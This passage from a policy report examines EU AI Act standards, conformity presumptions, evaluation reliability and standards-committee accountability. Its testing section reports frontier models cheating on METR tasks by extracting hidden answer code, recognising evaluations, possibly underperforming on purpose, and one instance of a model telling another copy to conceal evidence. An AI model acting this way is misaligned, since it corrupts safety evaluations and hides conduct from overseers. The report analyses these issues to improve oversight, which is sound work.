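This is clearer than asking whether a change feels substantial, but Ferrario offers it as a conceptual aid, not a tested compliance procedure. Read literally, the requirement of a constant level would make any measurably improved system count as a new one. Ferrario combines the separate commitments into one overall level, which can stay the same despite a small loss in one of them, but someone still has to decide how much of a gain in accuracy may offset a loss of fairness.

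Ferrario also finds no test in the Act for whether two versions in use at the same time count as the same system. Frontier developers often sell a model in several configurations, with different tools or different amounts of computing power per answer. Without such a test, a developer could get a certificate for a cautious configuration and let customers assume it covers the others.

A product built on another company's model may also change when that model is updated. If the hiring software calls a frontier model over the internet, an update by the model's developer may change the software's behaviour even though the company that makes the software has not touched its own code. That company can stay on a fixed version of the model, but only while the developer keeps it available.

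The rules for older systems give some providers a reason not to update them. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without certification until its design changes significantly, when the full requirements apply. This spares companies from having to redesign old products immediately, but a provider may lose its exemption by making a safety improvement.

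### Ways to keep the detail up to date

The Official Journal cites EN 18286:2026, a dated edition. If CEN and CENELEC publish a new edition, providers who follow it gain no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the new edition too. The law could instead refer automatically to the latest edition.

For EN 18286, that would have saved three of the 41 months, but it would also have removed the Commission's check before citation, which is how officials caught the blank passwords in the radio equipment standards. A compromise would be to let updates to test sets take effect automatically unless the Commission objected within, say, 30 days, and to keep full review for everything else. The Commission would need staff who could judge a new test that quickly.

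Makers can also use newer standards that don't give them a presumption of conformity. When cited standards for medical devices were late, regulators introduced an approach based on standards that reflected the state of the art, according to adamleonsmith.

The Commission could give its citation of a test protocol an expiry date, so that the presumption of conformity lapsed after 12 months unless someone showed that the protocol still worked. At present, an outdated standard keeps its legal effect until somebody acts. The US FRONTIER Act includes a milder version, a yearly review.

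Expiry dates work only if the authorities enforce them even when no replacement is ready. The 2026 postponement is discouraging because legislators changed the date when standards were missing. An expiry rule would be more credible if it named a fallback in advance, such as direct assessment by a notified body against the goals set in law. Frontier developers could afford that assessment, but a small company making medical software might not be able to.

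The October 2025 measures shorten the process after the public enquiry. For EN 18286, resolving comments, voting and adoption took just under six months, so skipping those steps could have saved at most that much. It would not have shortened the 29 months of drafting, so using a small drafting group may save more time than dropping the vote.

When CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, the standard has less consensus behind it, and the committee leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version. The draft on risk management drew more than 400 requests for reconsideration before it reached the enquiry. If a consumer group found a serious fault at the enquiry stage, companies could still gain a presumption of conformity by following the faulty text until the next version appeared. According to ETUC, some of the committee's experts raised concerns about the measures, and its chair drew up an implementation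 plan in response.

The Commission has agreed to assess each requested standard before the standard goes to enquiry. This should catch conflicts with the Act, but it does not replace the agreement of the people the standard will affect.

Combining these remedies would help more with a revision than with a first version. If experts needed six months to redraft a test standard and three for the enquiry, and publication and legal effect followed at once, the revision would take nine months. If METR's measure kept doubling every four months, it would rise almost fivefold in that time. With the ordinary vote and citation, the revision would take about 18 months, and the measure would rise more than twentyfold. Both procedures would produce tests designed for weaker models than those in use, but the gap would be much smaller with the faster one.

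The committee could keep management processes in the harmonised standard and move content that goes out of date quickly into documents that are easier to change. It has already done something similar with the risk management standard. It set aside a catalogue of risks to finish the standard sooner, and by July 2026 it was preparing a checklist of AI risks as a technical report. Following a technical report gives no presumption of conformity, but the committee can replace the report without changing the standard.

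For frontier models, the standard could specify who chooses the tests, how much access testers get and what they must publish, while specialists update the tests. This is the most promising remedy because it does not require a standards body to reach consensus as fast as developers release models. Each certificate would have to name the model version, its configuration and the edition of the tests, and it should lapse once the specialists find that those tests are no longer adequate for new models.

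## Whether passing a technical test shows that a frontier model is safe

The case for a two-tier design also assumes that meeting the technical standards is good evidence of meeting the legal requirements. For a frontier model, much of that evidence would come from tests, and even an up-to-date test can mislead a certifier. It may give a different result when repeated. It may also measure something other than the hazard. The Class 0 fire rating, for example, covered the surface of the panels used on Grenfell Tower, but the danger was in their core. Even a repeatable, relevant result may not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, as the law requires.

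### A certificate that depends on the scoring rule

A standard could let a frontier model pass if its 50% time horizon were under 24 hours. None does, but someone might defend such a rule by arguing that a model that can't work alone for a day is unlikely to run a long cyberattack by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure to express AI abilities in human terms, not to certify models, but it does produce a number that a standard could use to set a pass mark.

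In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Is the estimate under 24 hours? | Is the whole interval under 24 hours? |
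|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No | No |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range | No | No |

GPT-5.6 Sol would be certified under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, but not under either of the other two rules. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. Its tasks also can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a 24-hour pass mark would be outside the test's range.

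METR usually scores cheating as a failure. This makes sense for measuring useful work, because a customer who orders a program gains nothing from a copied answer. It makes less sense for limiting danger. A model that breaks into the test environment has shown some of the ability that a hacking test should detect, yet scoring the break-in as a failure lowers the model's measured time horizon and helps it pass. A model that cheated on every long task would look harmless. Counting every exploit as a success would overstate the model's ability, since finding a bug in one test doesn't show that it could do a week of engineering.

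A standard could avoid the choice by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then fail under all three scoring rules, but other models might fail only because the test was imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Harder tasks could narrow the interval and turn a fail into a pass without any change to the model. The stricter rule is still better for a serious hazard, because it gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. Under a rule based on the estimate alone, a developer could repeat a noisy test until it produced a low estimate.

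Some evidence suggests that the measure is repeatable. When METR (2026) re-measured 14 models with new tasks and new testing software, the results generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals, though wide intervals make that more likely. METR did not re-measure the other 19 models it had earlier estimates for, partly because some were no longer publicly available. An authority that wanted to check an old certificate could have the same problem unless the law required developers to keep the certified version.

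### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. A model plays them through a harness, the software that connects it to the test and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations.

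Scores also depended on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed the model, but mostly with the Standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, they never fell below 96.7%. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but tests of dangerous abilities also need a harness. If a standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, Astra would need them when tested with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness.

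OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on retained reasoning and summarised conversations. OpenAI had investigated because the score looked too low, and it already uses both settings in its own products. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers because it treats them alike. To judge a hazard, however, a certifier needs the settings that bring out the most ability, since a determined attacker will look for them too.

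OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for a higher score. If a low score earned a certificate, the developer would have no such reason, so the certifier would have to search for settings that raise the score. A high score on a hacking test shows that the model can hack, but a low score shows only that these testers did not find that ability with the settings they used.

Readers also lose track of test conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW had itself published the comparison without warning readers of this difference. A buyer who sees only the score on a certificate could easily make the same mistake.

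The test can also contain errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or roughly one in six of the whole set, had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. Such flaws make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes them look stronger than they are, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

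### Whether the tasks resemble the hazard

Even a well-made test may involve the wrong tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences that METR acknowledges between its original tasks and real work. All the original tasks can be scored automatically, none involves other autonomous agents, and few penalise a mistake heavily.

Results from real work suggest that these differences matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly overestimate what AI can do on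 real research. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR use different tasks and judge success differently.

METR has begun to address the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

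If tests exaggerate what models can do in practice, a limit on test scores leaves a margin of safety. That is reassuring for hazards that depend on judgement, such as a model running a research programme without people, but less so for hacking, where an attacker can check automatically whether a break-in worked, much as METR's scoring software does.

A 50% success rate is also an odd threshold for an attack. Suppose a model breaks into a server in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The attacker may not care about the failed attempts. A hazard test for such attacks would need a threshold much lower than 50%, and testers would need many more runs to measure success rates that low.

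### Models that recognise a test

A certifier has to assume that a model behaves in a test as it will in use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly when testers look for dangerous abilities, or behave well when they examine its conduct. It might learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests.

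METR's observation makes good behaviour harder to interpret, although it does not by itself invalidate a result, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour. OpenAI's reported incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of a model to conceal evidence. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since it might have learned to evade detection. A clean result could therefore mean that the developer had fixed the problem or that the model had become better at hiding it.

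Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose. For GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also describes an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for OpenAI whose answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. These methods work only if the developer's answers are true and it has not trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. METR says the usual testing before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

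### What standards contain in older industries

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment article, compares AI standards with those for products such as medical devices. Manufacturers in the older industries typically rate each hazard by severity and likelihood and place it in a three-by-three or five-by-five grid. A policy then determines which boxes in the grid represent tolerable risks. IEC 61508, a standard for the safety functions of electronic systems, assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" according to the risk from a failure and lists the measures for each level in a table.

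The requirements for tests can be just as exact. The European Commission's specification for medical tests that detect conditions such as HIV sets out how many experiments to run, which measurements to record, which thresholds to exceed, and whether laypeople or experts should administer the test.

AI standards had little of this when Pouget and Zuhdi wrote. They cite a JRC study that rated eight promising AI standards as middling or poor in maturity and detail. One standard for autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, defines five measurable levels of transparency but does not link them to risk, so a developer can't tell which level its product needs. General standards for AI risk management require companies to set criteria for acceptable risk but give no useful guidance on how to set them. EN 18286 has appeared since, but it covers management and not testing.

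Pouget and Zuhdi attribute part of the gap to the technology. Engineers can divide ordinary software into components, check each one and then check the combination. They can't do this with most machine learning systems, because nobody designed their internal workings by hand. For this reason, the software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems. Assessors have to rely on testing, which may not reveal how a system will behave in new situations. For example, self-driving cars from Waymo and Cruise had unacceptable accidents after more than a million miles of evaluation.

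A laboratory can also check the HIV test by running it on blood samples whose status is already known and counting the errors. Nobody can check a test for catastrophic AI risk this way, because there is no collection of models known to have caused mass casualties.

Regulators can sometimes manage without AI standards. Many medical devices containing AI have received CE marking even though no standard covered the AI. Most had narrow uses and were trained on well-defined datasets, so regulators had enough information to judge them. A general-purpose model has neither, so its testers tend to focus on generic risks, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data.

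### From legal duties to a list of checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 48 smaller requirements and matches these to 66 verification activities. It classifies each activity as either a control, such as confirming that a person can override the system, or a test of how the system performs.

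All seven activities for human oversight are controls. Robustness and accuracy have five tests, but even these may not determine whether a system is good enough. For resistance to attack, the assessor checks whether the provider has carried out adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the system fail. An assessor could confirm this without deciding how many successful attacks are too many. Buscemi and colleagues leave specific metrics and procedures to later work in each sector, and they do not cover general-purpose models. Their work makes it harder for two assessors to check entirely different things under the same article.

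*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), an Austrian study, used numerical measures to assess software that reads viewers' facial expressions and changes the course of a film in an art installation. The criteria came from a catalogue by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The original version of the software was right about 54% of the time, which had seemed acceptable. Testing then showed that it gave its answers an average probability of about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing blindly among four emotions.

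The team rebuilt the system and raised its accuracy to 68.19%, above the 60% minimum, and it passed on reliability and fairness. But its accuracy for people over 70 was only 45.61%. The team accepted this because it had found no more training data for that age group and older people were not the installation's main audience. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but it would be indefensible to pass the same software with the same figure for use in a care home.

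The pass therefore depended on a judgement about acceptable harm, which could not be derived from any accuracy figure. The team also assessed its own system, on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions. It states that the result does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

### What a standard could require instead

Supporters of the two-tier design can do without pass marks, because a standard can specify how to test and leave the verdict to someone else. ARC Prize already records each model's reasoning level and token limit (the amount of text it may process) and reports results from the two harnesses separately. A standard for frontier models could require developers to report results under every reasonable scoring rule and the strongest settings anyone has found, with confidence intervals. Officials would then have seen all three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of a single pass.

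Under this approach, a certificate would mean only that someone had tested the model properly. A public official would still have to decide whether the results were acceptable, so certificates would no longer give the yes-or-no answer that makes them convenient.

A standard could also require a safety case, in which test results are only part of the evidence. METR reasoned in a similar way in its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though the report is not a formal safety case. METR had previously found that small advances on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks, including the risk of a model copying itself and running outside human control. It then argued that the new model was a small advance, because OpenAI had made no changes to its design, training incentives or access that were critical to these risks. METR used the model's time horizon, estimated at between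 75 and 350 minutes, to check that argument. A critic could dispute any of these steps separately.

An argument of this kind can still hold if one test fails. When the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was unusable, METR still concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. But OpenAI had supplied those scores, and reasoning from a trend fails when a model departs from it.

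Safety cases lack the uniformity and much of the legal certainty that companies want from standards. A standard can list what a safety case must contain, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether its argument is convincing, and outsiders may be unable to follow it at all. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could disclose its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

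Certifiers could instead assess the developer's process, though this would not show how dangerous any particular model is. Such a certificate is most useful when it covers the practices that make tests believable. METR's reasons for confidence in OpenAI included the company's extensive monitoring of models used internally, its willingness to share incidents and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. A test of the finished model might reveal none of these practices, but an auditor with enough access could check them all from records.

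Legislators could write these limits into the presumption of conformity. A developer that followed a harmonised standard on testing would be presumed to have met its duty to test, but not to have kept the risk acceptably low. It would still have to persuade an official that the results, together with everything else known about the model, justified releasing it. The authorities would then no longer have to presume that a dangerous model was safe because it had passed a faulty test.

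## Who writes the technical detail and who answers for it

The last premise of the case for the two-tier design is that public authorities can hold accountable the people who write the technical detail.

### How a standard can set the level of risk

Article 9 of the AI Act does not define "acceptable" risk, so a technical standard could set a limit that no legislator had voted on. Suppose a harmonised standard allowed hiring software to reject up to 5% of qualified applicants by mistake, and the Commission cited it as covering Article 9. Authorities would have to presume that software with an error rate of 4% complied. If 100,000 qualified people applied through that software each year, it would wrongly reject about 4,000 of them. Under a limit of 1%, the same software would get no presumption of conformity.

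The objection to the two-tier design is that the people who write the standard decide how much risk the public bears if the law says only that risk must be acceptable and authorities must presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the law. The European Ombudsman made a related point in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which says that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about high-risk systems as well as technical ones.

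In *Standard Setting*, a guide to the AI Act's standards, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) suggest that a standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, who should judge it and when to consult the people affected, rather than set a numerical limit. They doubt that the committee writing the standard could set limits like those for lead in food, which rest on long experience with the same kinds of product. But without a limit in the standard, the company would choose its own, and an employer may tolerate more wrongful rejections than applicants would.

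The European Commission's criteria for reviewing standards do not resolve this. Under them, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. Doing both is hard when the law uses a word like "acceptable", because setting a figure interprets the law and omitting one leaves the choice open.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The national standards bodies that appoint JTC 21's experts usually charge organisations a fee to join their committees. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, so most depend on an employer for their salary and travel costs. A code of conduct requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even against the wishes of whoever pays them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the experts comply, because the discussions are confidential.

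There is no official count of the experts by type of employer. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. The most detailed count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, which worked out the affiliations itself. Euronews (2025) reported its figures for the committee's 143 members:

| Affiliation | Members | Share |
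|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Civil society | About 13 | 9% |
| All others | About 52 | 36% |

Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon.

The European Commission cites a different result, from a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent to the experts in March 2025. It asked about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate.

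The two results may be compatible, because they depend heavily on how each count treats consultants. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count had described themselves as independent, 62% of the members would have fallen outside the company category. A consultant may be independent and still have a large AI developer as a client. Neither count can show how many do without a list of clients, which Corporate Europe Observatory wants the consultants to disclose, among other things.

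Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on standards for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. But only the national bodies vote on the finished text, and drafting takes years of unpaid meetings, which a large company can staff more easily than a charity. The available evidence supports the claim that companies and consultants have a large presence, but not that they control the result.

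The Commission defends the companies' presence by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. Both points are true and are reasons to include companies, but neither is a reason to keep their identities from the public.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

The first of two important rulings, *James Elliott* (2016), concerned a youth centre in Dublin. The builder had used crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and sued the supplier when the building cracked. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice said it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. It relied partly on the Commission's role, which includes "detailed monitoring" of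 the standards organisations.

The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under national contract law. A company that follows a standard can therefore still lose a private lawsuit.

After the ruling, the European Commission revised its template for requesting standards, wrote guidance for the officials who check them, and moved its citations of standards to the legislation series of the Official Journal. But the case concerned what a standard meant, not whether it was good enough, and it left unclear how someone harmed by a weak standard could challenge its content.

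In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the organisations that sell standards. The Court ruled that the public's interest in being able to read the law outweighed those interests, so the Commission had to disclose the standards. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects them.

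The Court also did not decide whether the public may see how a standard was drafted. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) lists access to agendas, minutes and participants' names among the questions the Court left open. The Commission argues that the ruling covers only cited standards, because a draft has no legal effect. It also says that it must refuse access to drafting documents where disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

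Under the Commission's interpretation, EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Commission cited it, so anyone can now ask for the text. Readers can check whether the final standard still makes the confidential channel for staff concerns optional, but the text does not record who argued for or against making it compulsory.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August 2025 that it did not hold these documents. Yet at least five officials in its AI Office can read the committee's folders on a platform that CEN and CENELEC control. EU rules on access to documents apply to what the Commission holds, so this arrangement helps keep the working papers from the public.

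In July 2025, before that reply arrived, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that the Commission was failing to ensure an open and balanced process for writing documents with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations, and make consultants disclose their clients.

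The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. She questioned an earlier statement by the European Commission (2025) that seemed hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*. The Commission had said it was "not responsible for the content" that standards organisations produce, or for how they produce it, and could only decide whether to endorse the result.

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that technical content was a matter for the standards organisations. It also maintained that these were private bodies whose structure and procedures were internal to them.

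The Commission also rejected the rules for expert groups, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that supply AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good argument against requiring every expert to be free of conflicts, but not against requiring them to disclose conflicts. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

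Anjinho wrote in April 2026 that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but that important issues about transparency remained. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She addressed the request to the Commission rather than to CEN and CENELEC, which implies she did not accept that their procedures were purely an internal matter. An Ombudsman cannot compel an EU institution to act, so the request does not by itself make any minutes public.

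On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that would increase transparency and make certain standards freely accessible, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The Parliament and the Council still have to consider it. Free access to finished standards would help small companies that now have to buy them, but it would not show whose interests shaped the text.

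### Whether fundamental rights can become thresholds

Harmonised standards had mostly dealt with physical safety before the AI Act, and the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that fundamental rights might appear to be a new challenge. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret these rights.

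A threshold arguably cannot capture a right, partly because rights protect individuals. If software rejects an applicant because of her disability, a low average error rate does not justify the rejection. Courts also judge many restrictions on rights by their purpose and by whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Face recognition might be justified in a search for a kidnapped child but not in a search for fare dodgers, even if the error rate is the same.

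Choosing what to measure can be a decision about what equality means. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Software that selects exactly the qualified applicants selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To select 40% of each group, it would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. Some people would call the first result fair, while others would object that the qualification reflects earlier discrimination. Whoever writes the standard takes a side in this dispute by choosing whether to require equal accuracy or equal selection rates.

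Supporters of standards reply that a standard can fix the procedure and leave the value judgement to authorities and courts. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, accept that general AI standards cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. They would have general standards specify families of tests, records and the form of the evidence, while separate documents for each sector would add thresholds. A standard for medical triage, for instance, could set the minimum share of serious cases a system must catch and require its confidence estimates to be reliable for each demographic group.

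A standard that required the hiring company to report selection rates and error rates for men and women, with confidence intervals and the reasons for any trade-off, would help authorities and courts even if they disagreed with the company's choice. A judge could see the choice and overrule it. Without the standard, the company might never have measured the difference between men and women.

However, if a standards committee wrote the sector documents, the value judgement would only move to another committee. A committee of medical experts has more relevant knowledge than JTC 21, but patients did not elect it either. Courts can decide only the cases that reach them, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

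The reply therefore works only if the presumption of conformity covers only the duty to test and document the system. If the Commission cited a procedural standard as covering all of Article 9, authorities would have to presume that the risk was acceptable because the required documents were complete.

### How much the safeguards achieve

The Commission's review before citation is the most powerful safeguard, because a standard gives no presumption of conformity without it. Some evidence suggests that the review is substantive. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft AI standard and found problems, including with the level of technical detail.

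The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. But when the law requires that risk be acceptable, deciding whether a standard meets that requirement involves judging how much risk it allows. The Commission therefore has more power over how much risk is accepted, and more responsibility for it, than its description suggests.

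The Commission's reviewers are also close to the drafting. Five of the seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21 work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation, and the Commission is relying on the same unit for much of the expertise to assess the finished standards. For other laws, it can use outside consultants. Officials who attended the meetings will understand the text better, but may find it harder to reject a draft they helped to guide, especially when it is already late. The checklist they use was also designed for products. Under one criterion, requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources, which is difficult to apply to a quality management standard such as EN 18286.

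Formal objections are a weaker check, because a consumer group that finds a dangerous clause has to persuade a government or a parliamentary majority to object. By the time a standard has been cited, companies may have built their procedures around it, which makes withdrawing the citation politically harder.

Public funding helps some outside groups take part in standards work. On average, the Commission provides €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. This total of about €4.2 million covers all their standards work, of which AI is only a small part. The money has made a difference, as the roles of ANEC and ETUC in JTC 21 show. But these groups still struggle with the length of the process and lack specialist skills, and ECOS appears only to monitor the AI work.

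Faster drafting makes these difficulties worse. In 2022, ETUC noted that the Commission was trying to speed up the AI standards while legislators were still negotiating the Act. Some of the committee's experts raised concerns about the emergency measures of October 2025, which let CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote. Pouget and colleagues explain that a working group that rejects a country's comments on a draft normally risks that country voting against the final version. Without that vote, the group has less reason to compromise. Small drafting groups also leave out organisations that cannot spare an expert at short notice.

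Skipping the vote is easier to defend for a correction to a test method than for a first standard on discrimination or acceptable risk. Engineers can check a correction against results, but the main reason to accept a committee's decision on a question of values is that the people affected had a say in it.

Public bodies could write the detail through common specifications. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Unlike committee members, ministers and commissioners answer to parliaments. But the government guidance that failed at Grenfell Tower shows that having public bodies write the detail is a safeguard only if someone else can examine the evidence and challenge the text.

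If a public official decides what risk is acceptable, standards committees can still help by setting out the consequences of different thresholds. For the hiring software, the committee would explain how to measure wrongful rejections and how a limit of 1% or 5% would affect employers and applicants. The official would then choose between the limits, and members of parliament could question the choice.

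This division of work would matter even more for frontier models, where excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could leave too few experts to design the tests. Publishing the experts' employers and clients instead would let them contribute while allowing outsiders to see, for example, that the people proposing a lenient hacking test worked for companies whose models would have failed a stricter one.

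## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The technical detail for frontier models under the AI Act comes from a code of practice, not from a standards body. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025, 15 months before citing the first AI standard.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act's heaviest duties on model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. This definition covers new models as they become the most advanced, so legislators don't have to amend it whenever a better model appears.

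Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Developers need to know in advance whether the duties apply to them, so the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The developer must then notify the Commission, but it may argue that its model's particular characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

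The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in *Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the quality or size of the training data. Designation could cover a small but capable model like o1-mini, but the Commission would have to notice the model first, whereas the developer of a model above the threshold has to notify the Commission.

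The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It must do so when better algorithms or hardware make the number outdated. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission still had not changed it.

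### Duties without a certificate

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
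- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These duties work like essential requirements, because they bind the provider but let it choose how to comply. "Adequate" cybersecurity is as general as the "appropriate" accuracy that Article 15 requires of high-risk systems. The duty to assess and mitigate risks also includes risks from a model's development, so it covers an earlier stage than a requirement that applies only to products on the market.

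No notified body examines the model, and the provider receives no certificate and affixes no CE marking. The provider decides for itself that it has met its duties and releases the model, and the Commission may check later. In November 2026, several civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report about computing power and test results.

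### What a provider gains by signing

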